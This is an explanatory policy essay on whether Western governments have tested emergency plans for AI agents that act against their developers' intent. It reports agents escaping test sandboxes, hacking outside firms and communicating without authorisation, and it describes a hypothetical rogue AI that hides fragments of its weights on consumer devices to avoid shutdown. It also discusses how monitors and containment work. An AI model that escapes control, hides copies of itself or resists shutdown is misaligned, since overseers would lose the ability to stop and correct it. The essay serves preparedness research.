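# Whether Western governments have tested their emergency procedures for an AI model that acts against its developers' intent

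## What a control incident is, and what it means to test a procedure

Governments keep emergency procedures for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks. These written plans set out who takes charge, which legal powers they may use and whom they call first. An AI model that does serious damage on its own, against the intent of the company that built it, is a newer kind of emergency. It is much less clear whether the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have procedures that fit it, or whether anyone has tested them.

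The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A trained model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model. Many developers keep their weights secret, but some publish them, creating an open-weight model whose copies they can never recall. A model alone only turns input into output. It becomes an AI agent when someone connects it to software tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act on its own towards a goal.

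In the summer of 2026, several agents took actions that their developers had not wanted. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from sandboxes, the closed-off computer environments for testing agents, and had hacked real organisations and websites. Many of the companies' researchers think that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over those months. Nobody can give a firmer number, which suggests that the monitoring is inadequate.

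### Control incidents and near-misses

The US government defined a control incident in October 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies use the term "SI control incident" because "super intelligence" has been the administration's official name for all AI since September.

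A control incident is an event in which one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach limits the operator set to define the task or preserve human oversight. These limits can be implicit, so breaking an unwritten rule counts. An incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if no outside party is harmed.

"Uninstructed" here means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent follows them (a prompt injection), the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed. The same goes for a model in which someone has planted a backdoor. A hijacked agent therefore falls outside the definition, even if it does the same damage as one that nobody hijacked.

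The reason for this distinction is that a hijacking has a human culprit, and existing cyber procedures are built to deal with one. But the distinction is probably hard to use in the first hours of an emergency. Responders who see an agent moving through a network may not yet be able to tell whether somebody is steering it, and a procedure that starts only once they know will start late. In its own press release, the NSA (2026) described control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent", which, read plainly, also covers a hijacked agent.

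The agencies have a separate category, near-misses, for events that did not become control incidents but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. For example, it is a near-miss if an engineer finds an unguarded route out of a sandbox an hour before an agent would have used it. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to set up their own severity scoring and leave further work on severity scores for later. For now, the term "control incident" covers both an agent that sends an unauthorised email and one that breaks into a power company.

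### How this differs from a cyber incident

A control incident is one caused by an AI system, whereas a cyber incident is one that targets a computer system or the information on it. US law defines a cyber incident mainly by the danger it poses to the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or of an information system. One event can be both, as when an AI agent under test breaks into another firm's server. But an agent might instead operate machinery, move money or contact outsiders without permission, and the agencies point out that such a control incident may fall entirely outside the cyber domain.

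NIST staff had made a similar distinction some months earlier, in slides for a workshop that May (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). They separated attacks on AI ("AI as the object") from misuse or malfunction of AI ("AI as the subject"). The first group includes stolen models and poisoned training data. The second ranges from criminals using a model to help build a bioweapon to models gaming their own objectives. Control incidents are in the second group, at the malfunction end of the range.

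Most existing guidance was written for cyberattacks. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which NIST published in November with the findings of the May workshop, still listed as future work an update of SP 800-61, NIST's standard guide to cyber incident response. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, says such guidance deals badly with two problems: nobody can observe why an AI system decided as it did, and its abnormal behaviour may be uncontrollable. Responders who cannot tell how much is affected may then shut down far more than they need to.

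### Loss of control

The most severe kind of control incident is called loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND, describes it as a situation where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. If a test agent breaks into a website and its operator shuts it down an hour later, that is a control incident. It becomes loss of control if the operator tries to shut the agent down and fails, and the agent goes on to do serious harm.

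*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the stricter definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a much broader definition, which includes any AI system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended and would therefore cover nearly every control incident.

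Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared these and other definitions and found no agreement even on whether loss of control can be reversed. They propose degrees instead:

- Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and stays below the economic damage that US agencies use to mark a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
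- Strict loss of control is permanent and of the greatest possible severity, such as human extinction.

The definition of a control incident determines when an emergency procedure starts. If it is too broad, officials hear so many alarms that they start ignoring them, a danger Stix and colleagues call "crying wolf". Officials using a narrow definition may wait until there is little left to do. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system has gained significant control over resources before anyone notices. They also found no clear escalation threshold, meaning an agreed sign or severity at which an incident passes to a higher level of authority. Setting one will be even harder if the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* is right that loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, because there would be no obvious moment to escalate.

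### The incident-response cycle

Responders divide their work into stages. NIST, NSA and CISA use five (prepare, detect, respond, recover, report) and divide ten practices among them. An invented case shows how the stages fit together. A company wants to know how well its new agent finds security flaws, so it puts the agent in a sandbox with a few dummy servers and tells it to break into one.

To prepare for the test, engineers restrict the agent's network access to a short list of addresses. They build a switch that ends the agent's processes immediately, write down who may use it, and practise using it. The agencies advise companies to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations". In this sandbox, a misconfigured gateway meant for software updates also lets other traffic out to the internet.

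*Detect.* The agent finds the gateway and breaks into the server of an unrelated firm, looking for a solution to its task. A monitor, quite likely another AI model, flags the traffic. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation nonprofit METR, told Congress in October 2026 that companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch their test models because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying on such monitors alone. In this example, an engineer reads the alert, checks the instructions and finds that nobody asked for the break-in.

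*Respond.* The first job is containment, which means keeping the incident from spreading until its cause is removed. The engineer closes the gateway, ends the agent's processes and cancels any passwords it picked up. Colleagues save the logs to find out whether the agent left anything behind, such as a message for other agents or a copy of the model weights. Gruetzemacher treats removing the threat as a separate step. If responders relax containment before the threat is fully removed, the incident can spread again.

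To *recover*, the team repairs the gateway, verifies that the sandbox is now secure, and only then restarts the test. The agencies want senior executives to hear about the risks and then take part in the decision to restart.

*Report.* The company tells the firm whose server the agent entered, notifies the government and publishes an account. Reporting is last in the list but need not wait until the end, since the agencies intend companies to consult the practices throughout an incident, and the affected firm would want to know early.

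The agencies wrote for organisations that train or test agents, and the government's small part in the company's cycle is to be notified. For the government, that notice is the *detect* stage, and all the later stages are still to come. It has to judge whether the notice is serious, decide who is in charge, and then warn other possible victims. If the company cannot or will not stop the agent, the government also has to find a legal power to compel the company to do so, or another way to stop the agent.

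Recovery also assumes that people can get back to roughly where they were. An incident is irreversible when they cannot, in any of three senses:

- Copies of the model are running or stored where nobody can recall them all.
- The harm cannot be undone.
- Nobody can switch the system off without causing comparable harm, as when stopping it would mean cutting the power to hospitals.

### The ladder of testing

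A written procedure records what people are expected to do, and organisations run exercises to find out what they will actually do. The United States has a common doctrine for exercises covering every kind of hazard, the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020). It divides exercises into those that people talk through and those in which they act in real time, for instance by opening communications or mobilising staff. It also recommends a programme of increasing complexity over several years, though not necessarily in a fixed order.

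The table sets the main types between a plan that nobody has tried and a real emergency.

| Rung | What people do | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Assign roles and name powers on paper | That someone has thought about the problem | That anyone knows the plan or could follow it |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through their decisions in an invented crisis | Where the plan has gaps, and where officials disagree about who decides | That messages arrive, tools work or steps take as long as people assume |
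| Drill | Carry out one function, usually within one organisation | That this function meets a set standard | That it works alongside everything else |
| Functional exercise | Use their real communications, powers and tools against a simulated event | That command staff can decide and coordinate under time pressure | That action on the ground succeeds, since the movement of resources is usually simulated |
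| Full-scale exercise | Deploy real people and equipment, often from several agencies | That the parts of the response work together, and what resources they need | That the response would cope with an event unlike the scenario |
| Real event | Respond | What the response achieved that time | That it would work in a different or worse case |

Emergency exercises differ more in how much of the response is real than in how long they take. *Exercise Types*, a guide from the US hospital system Yale New Haven Health, puts a tabletop exercise at four to eight hours and a drill at two to four. It says a functional exercise also takes four to eight hours, though it can run for days, and a full-scale exercise takes at least one full day. In a functional exercise, the command staff's actions are real and the other resources are simulated. In a full-scale exercise, people may deploy and act "as if a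 real incident had occurred", according to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*.

Suppose the company has failed to stop the escaped agent described earlier. At a tabletop exercise, a minister announces that she would order the data centre to cut the agent off. A lawyer may reply that no statute lets her do so, and that finding alone would justify the exercise. But if nobody objects, the discussion moves on as if the order had been written, delivered and obeyed. In a functional exercise, an official has to draft the order, get it signed and reach somebody at the company at three in the morning, all in real time. A drill could be as small as one engineer shutting down a harmless agent and timing how long it takes to stop. A full-scale exercise would combine all of these, with the data centre's staff actually disconnecting machines.

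The doctrine lists "validate plans and procedures" among the goals of a tabletop exercise, so a government that has held a single tabletop can correctly say, in the doctrine's terms, that it has validated its plan. But the doctrine expects a tabletop to produce mainly recommended revisions. For a procedure that depends on speed and on reaching the right people, a functional exercise is a more sensible minimum for calling it "tested".

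In a functional exercise, evaluators watch what the participants do and compare it with the plan. Every type of exercise in the table should lead to an after-action report and an improvement plan, with specific corrections that somebody follows up. Without these, a government has little evidence that it learned anything from the exercise.

Even a real event tests only the parts of a procedure that it uses. If a company ends a break-out by itself, nobody learns whether the government could have ordered it to. Exercises written for other emergencies have a similar limit. A cyber exercise with human attackers can show that agencies share information quickly and that the right people answer their phones, which would be useful in a control incident, but it is unlikely to raise the question of who may order a company to switch off its own model.

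## Three views of how governments should prepare

How much that gap matters depends on the emergency one expects. Many security professionals expect something like a bad cyberattack and would adapt the emergency systems governments already have. Researchers at several think tanks want a plan written for AI, backed by legal powers and practiced regularly. Others think a national response would come too late or have too little reach, so they want prevention and international agreement to come first. Few people hold strictly to one of these views, and some authors offer arguments for more than one.

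### Adapting what governments already have

The security professionals first object to how some people reason about AI hacking. Johnson (2026) interviewed Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, vice president of threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Guerrero-Saade takes the summer's hacks seriously but rejects some people's inference that AI will be able to hack everything, so it can control everything, so it will kill everyone. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objected similarly to an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of taking over the entire internet. Martin called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei did not explain how the agents would break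 in, how the botnet would persist or how it would escape law enforcement.

Martin's demand for a mechanism is useful in practice because defenders can try to interrupt a mechanism at every stage. An agent needs permissions and passwords, produces network traffic, and has to run on somebody's hardware. Security teams have decades of practice at monitoring and restricting all of these. Matt Hartman, a former senior cybersecurity official at CISA, told Johnson that companies can monitor what agents do, limit their permissions, detect anomalous behaviour and build in stronger safeguards. He accepts that such controls reduce capability and speed somewhat, which he considers a familiar trade-off in cybersecurity.

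Several of these experts described the hacks to Johnson as a failure by regulators and industry to use measures they already knew about, and complained about the absence of federal oversight and independent review. They argue that adequate tools exist, whether or not anyone uses them. This view omits the role government should play. Hartman's measures are for companies to apply to their own agents, so they give officials little help with a company that cannot or will not act.

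Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a different argument for working through existing institutions in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced their new research organisation, STABL. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, no authority can count on every copy behaving as intended or being kept under control, and society needs defences that work whichever model causes harm. They therefore want a broad range of defences, including alignment (making a model pursue what its developers intend) and resilience, which they call the most neglected.

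Kapoor and colleagues also argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this determines the pace of AI's effects on society more than the models' capabilities do. Their argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the picture of it as "a separate species". They take seriously the idea that AI could speed up its own progress by automating AI research. But in their first tests of long, open-ended research tasks, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced.

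The argument from slow change seems a weaker guide to emergencies than the argument from wide availability. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise itself around AI, but an agent that has got into its network does not have to wait. Slow change also means that defences are built slowly. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks.

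Resilience also matters to emergency planners because, according to Gruetzemacher, officials are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know the country can cope with one. He would start with food supply, pharmaceutical supply chains and backup for the power grid. A government could justify all of these on grounds other than AI, which makes them easier to get through a parliament than a limit on AI development.

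### A dedicated plan, with powers and exercises

In a July 2025 study for RAND, Somani and colleagues replied directly to the view that ordinary security is enough. They wrote that measures such as firewalls and malware detection are essential but may be insufficient against loss of control. They found gaps in detection, escalation and containment.

Detection depends mostly on developers, who test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Outside evaluators check only a limited part of this work. A model may also behave differently in testing than in use, and people can change an open-weight model and run it where nobody is monitoring it. Experts disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs are best. RAND's researchers want governments to agree with developers on a shared definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They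 also want governments to improve information sharing, including by tracking computing resources, and ask developers and researchers for standardised and more reliable tests.

Besides the missing threshold for an emergency response, they found that companies' published safety frameworks take no consistent approach to escalating risks. They recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting of risks and incidents, and that they set up disclosure channels and protections for whistleblowers inside AI companies. They address their call for escalation protocols and regular training exercises to developers, so a company could follow it fully without its government having practised anything.

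They think that containing a loss-of-control event requires advances in technical AI safety. In their view, developers should prepare quick and flexible containment measures, join others in researching better ones, and build safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Governments should help protect model weights from theft. Much of this is research, so emergency planners will have to work with whatever it has produced by the time an emergency comes.

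Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a way to deal with the missing threshold. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", arguing from evidence that the model poses no unacceptable danger. Anything that later weakens a claim in that document would count as an incident, without anyone first having to decide whether it was a "loss of control". For example, a company might claim that its model cannot help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit software flaws. If such a person then did so with the model's help, the company would have an incident to report, even if no one had been harmed.

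The company would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most. The agency would then coordinate an emergency containment if necessary. Afterwards it could investigate the cause, with extensive access to the model, and require all relevant companies to fix the weakness it found. Ortega modelled each step on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, reasoning that the worst AI incidents could also kill thousands of people within months.

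Ortega's proposal covers only models that a company has released to the public, whereas the escapes of summer 2026 were from test environments. He allows that companies could in principle write the same kind of document for models they use internally, and after that summer this looks more urgent. The proposal also depends on how precisely the company words its claims, since a vague claim is hard to weaken.

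Prompt reporting helps only if the official who receives the report can act on it. *Preparing for AI security incidents*, published in September 2025 by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, addresses this problem and makes 34 proposals for a British AI bill. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote it, told TIME that ministers might need action within hours but would be relying on laws 20 or 50 years old. They could pull the levers and find that "they're not really attached to anything". He wanted ministers to be able to demand information from AI companies, direct them in an emergency and restrict public access to their models. The UK government has refused to take a shutdown power.

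The Centre based its design on Britain's strategy for biological security. Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* lists its four objectives as anticipation, prevention, preparation and response. Preparation includes regular tests of a "whole of society" response that involves the leading AI companies, so the Centre, unlike RAND, puts officials into the exercise. Its reasoning partly resembles Kapoor's. Shaffer Shane assumes that governments will not regulate the models themselves very firmly and that more dangerous models will spread more widely than anyone would want, and he thinks governments should prepare for the consequences. The incidents he has in mind include terrorism and other misuse as well as control incidents.

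Stix and colleagues arrive at emergency plans from further back. To build their scale of severity they reviewed 130 works and drew out 12 concrete scenarios, which they compared by how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to interrupt. Because nobody can yet measure a model's dangerous capabilities reliably enough to govern by them, they look at what surrounds the model. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reduces this to three things that an operator can check now:

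- the deployment context, meaning what the system is for and where it runs, and whether a failure there could spread to other systems;
- the affordances, meaning the tools and openings through which it can affect the world;
- the permissions, meaning what it may do with those tools without asking, which should be the minimum for the task.

Most of this list resembles what Hartman proposes, but Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to erode such limits, as companies and armed forces give AI systems more important work and more freedom to do it. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some very advanced system has, or could get, enough access and resources for a single malfunction to cause a disaster. Safety would then require proof in advance that every such system will run for its whole working life without that malfunction, a standard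 no complex technology has met. They advise society to avoid or delay the state of vulnerability and, once in it, to prevent disaster with monitoring, restrictions and emergency plans that are comprehensive and easy to put into effect.

Gruetzemacher thinks a government's plan needs two kinds of response, because only some losses of control involve an AI system that works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents without such resistance, such as several trading systems reacting to one another faster than anyone can follow, he proposes circuit-breakers, automatic cut-outs like those that halt a falling stock market or shut down a nuclear reactor. They are quick to reset, and governments could start installing them with fairly little political difficulty. For a system that resists, he proposes a series of deliberate, escalating steps, from isolating one machine to cutting networks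 and finally power. Officials keep each step in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Preparing these steps is politically difficult, because someone has to decide before an emergency who may order the most drastic ones.

In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) write that it is uncertain how well legal and policy measures work against catastrophic AI harms, despite the many safeguards governments and companies have tried to establish.

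### Prevention and international agreement first

Two different doubts lead people to put prevention first. One is that a government can order a data centre on its own territory to shut down a model, but a copy in another country will keep running. Gruetzemacher observes that an incident may begin in one state and become entrenched globally, after which governments have to coordinate or violate one another's sovereignty. Someone with this doubt may still have great faith in emergency response if enough countries take part.

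In June 2026, Anthropic made a related argument that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that social institutions and alignment research can catch up. Without a global mechanism, it said, companies and governments would have to make hard safety decisions "while under competitive and geopolitical pressures". A country that pauses alone has to worry about the countries that carry on. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument but rejects its premise, citing the project's own research against the claim that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI.

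Chatham House, the British policy institute, suggests a form of international agreement that does not require a pause. Governments would draft crisis frameworks while there is no crisis, and settle the contentious matters of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty later, when they approve the texts and bring them into force. Before then, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and the UN's technology office could write protocols for cross-border incidents. The weakness is that a foreign request to switch off a data centre would raise questions of sovereignty, which governments would not settle until late in this plan.

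There is at least some common ground with China. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that in September 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese experts joined an international call for institutions devoted to AI "emergency preparedness". A year later, a Chinese national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services.

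The other doubt is about the AI system itself, and a treaty on emergency response would not resolve it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, told CBS News that people could not "unplug" a frontier model once it was deployed, because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that might prepare for defeat by splitting its weights into pieces, hiding them on consumer devices, and leaving behind a simple program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that governments are relaxing their emergency measures, it reassembles the system.

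*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts that a state might in principle use alone and at short notice: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools sent after the rogue system. Vermeer judged none of them reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025).

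If control is impossible to regain, no response plan helps, and all the useful work comes earlier. Many who accept this favour work on alignment or slower development. Gruetzemacher instead proposes safeguards that bring him close to the resilience camp. Engineers could give energy systems a rapid shutdown that only people can physically operate, or build hardware that requires cryptographic authorisation before an autonomous system can act. Even a very intelligent system would face these physical and mathematical limits, so recovery might become possible, though extremely costly.

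Other RAND researchers have similarly argued that the United States can protect its infrastructure against a future superintelligence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* replies that, if they were right, the same defences would also work against a rogue state with an obedient superintelligence or a company that tried to seize power with one, and even published models would no longer threaten human survival. The prospect of solving so many hard problems at once is a strong reason to attempt these defences, but also a reason to be wary of assuming they would succeed.

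The arguments for putting prevention first are strongest for the extreme case and apply much less to the moderate one. Agents had already escaped in the summer of 2026, and someone had to deal with them whether or not the escapes could have been prevented.

### Where the views part

People disagree about whether present procedures are adequate partly because they have different cases in mind. A cyber plan is useful against an AI agent loose in a company's network because the agent resembles an intruder. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* considers a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold, and says that no US federal plan governs what happens then. California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents, but the organisation says that reporting an incident is not the same as responding to it.

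The timing of detection is harder to settle, because both sides can use the same evidence. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, notes that unauthorised communication between agents had been visible inside OpenAI since May 2026, but the company grasped its wider significance only after a cybersecurity alert in July. Csernatoni argues that this shows machines coordinating at their own speed, while human institutions investigate afterwards and only as far as the companies share their data. A security professional could answer that two months is a long time and better monitoring would have caught the problem sooner. Both readings seem fair, though the second assumes that the next system will be as slow to do damage. On the Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale, measurable harm appears at level 4 and corrective measures no longer work by level 5, so a government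 that waits for harm has little room to act.

Whether anyone can stop a running model depends partly on the hardware it needs. Matt Tait, a former security specialist at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, says there is "zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could extract themselves and run in the wild, because they need machines that are in effect supercomputers and exist almost only in data centres. If he is right, governments would not find such a model on Coxon's thousands of ordinary computers. His argument is weaker against a copy running in another data centre, or a smaller model that needs less computing power.

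The three views also differ on who may give the order to act. In Hartman's account, the operator acts and needs no new authority to switch off its own system. Shaffer Shane wants ministers to be able to direct the company. Gruetzemacher would have more senior people decide on more destructive measures, but with his automatic circuit-breakers, the decision is made in advance by whoever sets the trigger. He mostly rules out automatic triggers for shutting down critical infrastructure, because a false alarm there could itself be a catastrophe.

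These differing views lead to disagreement about how governments should rehearse. If a control incident is a kind of cyberattack, the cyber exercises that governments already hold are fairly good practice. Those who want a dedicated plan need exercises in which the people who would handle a real incident work through the questions specific to AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The exercise was a discussion, so participants did not have to carry out the recommendation.

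Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a system has escaped its operator's control but has not yet spread to other hardware. During that period it still depends on computers that responders can identify, and a team that has rehearsed has a better chance of reaching them in time. This is a reason to practise even for very capable systems, which some people might consider unstoppable.

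## What the United States could do in an AI emergency

The US government's response would probably start with a phone call from the developer. Suppose the company in the earlier example finds that its test agent has broken into an unrelated firm's server. The company doesn't know everything else the agent has reached, and it asks the federal government for help. The Future Society found no federal plan for a system that crosses a dangerous threshold, so the officials who take the call would most likely use the national plan for cyberattacks, along with whatever AI guidance has appeared since.

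### The cyber plan and its leads

The 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan sets out how federal agencies work with one another, with companies and with state governments after a serious cyberattack. It is based on Presidential Policy Directive 41, which Barack Obama signed the same year. CISA (2024) published a draft update in December 2024 and took comments until 14 February 2025. No final version seems to have followed, so the 2016 plan remains in force, though the draft is a better guide to how CISA now expects to work.

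CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update Public Comment Draft* (2024) keeps the directive's division of the work into four "lines of effort":

- Asset response means helping victims protect their systems. CISA leads it.
- Threat response means investigating the attackers and acting against them. The Justice Department and the FBI lead it.
- Intelligence support comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center.
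- Affected entity response is the victim's own effort to keep operating and recover. If the victim is a private company, the federal government typically stays out of this part.

The NSA leads none of these, but its Super Intelligence Security Center helped write the October 2026 guidance on control incidents. NSA (2026) called that guidance particularly important for people who defend national security systems. In the example, the NSA would probably give technical advice to whoever was in charge.

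Who is in charge depends on how severe the incident looks. Federal officials rate cyber incidents on a common severity scale, and the plan begins to apply at level 2. From level 3 an incident counts as "significant", meaning it is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public health or a few other national interests. Officials may then set up a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, in which CISA, the FBI and the intelligence centre work out a joint response with the agencies responsible for the affected industries. The Cyber Response Group in the White House handles policy and settles disputes that the coordination group passes up to it. If the Cyber Response Group needs higher guidance, it makes recommendations to the Deputies Committee, where the second-ranking officials of the national security departments meet.

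A break-in at one ordinary firm would probably rate low on this scale. The definition of a significant incident covers likely future harm, so officials could rate the break-in higher if they expected the agent to go further. Officials can predict what human attackers will do from the group's past behaviour and apparent motives. They have much less evidence about a new model, and the people best placed to guess what it will do next work for the company that lost control of it. Officials would therefore want the developer in the coordination group from the first hour of a control incident, but under the draft, outsiders take part only "in limited circumstances".

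The plan covers most break-outs, because it defines a cyber incident as any event on a computer network that endangers the network, the information on it or infrastructure that computers control, and it doesn't require a human attacker. It is less clear whether the plan covers an agent that makes unauthorised payments with valid passwords, because every system involved may be working as it should. The plan also applies only to the cyber part of an incident. If an agent damaged a water plant, officials would manage the effects on the public under a separate 2003 directive, which makes the secretary of homeland security responsible for coordinating the response to domestic emergencies.

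The FBI's role is less suited to a control incident. The response phase in the draft includes attributing the incident and holding the perpetrators accountable, but the closest thing to a perpetrator here is the company that reported it. Responders need that company to talk freely because it has the logs, knows the model and may be able to switch the agent off. Its lawyers may well advise against this, at least until they know whether the FBI regards the company as a victim, a witness or a suspect.

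None of these arrangements gives the government power to make the company act. The plan, which CISA describes as a flexible framework, is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government. The 2016 directive doesn't change any agency's legal authority, so the coordination group can only combine powers its members already have. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix or disconnect their own systems, but it can't order a private developer to do so. The company gets expert help and a way to warn others if it cooperates, but if it refuses, the FBI would have to go to court or officials would have to find another statute to use.

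### The people who would answer the phone

A coordination plan also depends on people who know it, and the American cyber agencies have had a difficult two years. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described CISA in October as beleaguered and still recovering from major workforce cuts. CISA furloughed about two-thirds of its 2,540 employees during a funding lapse in February. According to Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Stalls Compliance Plans for Cyber Breach Reporting Rule*, the agency could not actively monitor threats to critical infrastructure during the lapse and had to cancel training and simulation exercises. If an AI model had acted against its developers' intent that month, CISA would have had far fewer staff available to respond than the plan assumes.

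CISA still lacked a permanent head in November, when its acting chief sent senior leaders a memo on operational priorities (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*, describes guidance to staff on what senior officials need to know about major risks, the country's preparedness and the agency's own ability to respond. Such guidance would be useful in the first hour of an AI emergency if it covered loss-of-control incidents.

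The White House's national cyber director is the president's main adviser on cyber policy, and the director's office worked with CISA on the draft plan. The director, Sean Cairncross, was leaving the government by 19 November. *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026) reports that he had lost favour while clashing with other officials over AI security. In an AI emergency, the offices involved in that dispute would have to agree quickly on who leads.

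### What Washington has added for AI

In January 2025, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry, published an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. The playbook is voluntary and grew out of two tabletop exercises. It explains what information about an AI security incident is useful for companies to give CISA, and how CISA will pass it on.

The playbook is of limited use in the example because it defines an incident as something that unlawfully endangers an AI system, the systems that depend on it or the information they store. Raunak and Cihon used this definition only for attacks *on* AI. The company's escaped agent is unharmed but endangers someone else's server. The hacked firm can report an ordinary cyber incident, but the playbook gives the developer little guidance on reporting its own agent.

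America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, stated that AI systems will sometimes fail and that planning can limit the damage to critical services. It therefore called for adding AI to the incident-response doctrine that the public and private sectors already use. It gave NIST the task of working with industry to include AI in standards, response frameworks and response teams' equipment, such as the "fly-away kit", a portable set of tools that a team takes to the site of an incident. But an AI agent spread across several cloud providers may not have a site. The plan also recommended that CISA revise its response playbooks so that agencies' security chiefs consult their AI chiefs.

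The security professionals in the previous section also favor adapting what already exists. Four months after the plan, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) called it "an ambitious foundation" but argued that the federal government still needed to strengthen its ability to manage AI risks, including by building the capacity to contain significant AI incidents.

NIST took up its task at a workshop on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Raunak and Cihon asked them whether existing guidance was sufficient, and proposed updating cyber incident practices for attacks on AI. They also proposed separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction that focus on harm to national security and public safety. Another set of slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguished information sharing from incident reporting. Information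 sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments for learning and prevention, while an incident report is a formal notification to a designated public authority. The 2025 playbook helps with information sharing rather than the incident reporting that an emergency requires.

NIST published its findings from the workshop in November. Its plans for further work include collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. NIST did not list the division of responsibility among federal agencies, perhaps because a standards body has no power to decide it.

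In May, CISA (2026) released guidance for organisations that use AI agents, together with the NSA and partner agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends limiting agents' autonomy, denying them unrestricted access to critical systems and monitoring them continuously. These measures are preventive, so they would help a hospital or a bank more than an official dealing with an agent already out of control.

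### The ten key practices

The most specific document is *Key Practices*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published after the summer's break-outs. It is meant mainly for training and testing highly capable agents that work on long tasks with little human supervision, though companies that only use such agents may apply it too.

Two of the ten practices belong to the *prepare* stage, and they go well beyond the restricted network access and quick shutdown in the earlier example. The first covers technical controls. Where possible, companies should discard computing infrastructure after one use, so that an agent cannot leave anything behind for the next one. They should limit communication between agents to intended channels and tell each agent clearly what is out of bounds. The agencies want companies to look especially closely at any route by which an agent could copy model weights or run a model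 without monitoring. This is probably the most valuable item for preventing an irreversible incident, because a copy that leaves the company's systems may be impossible to retrieve.

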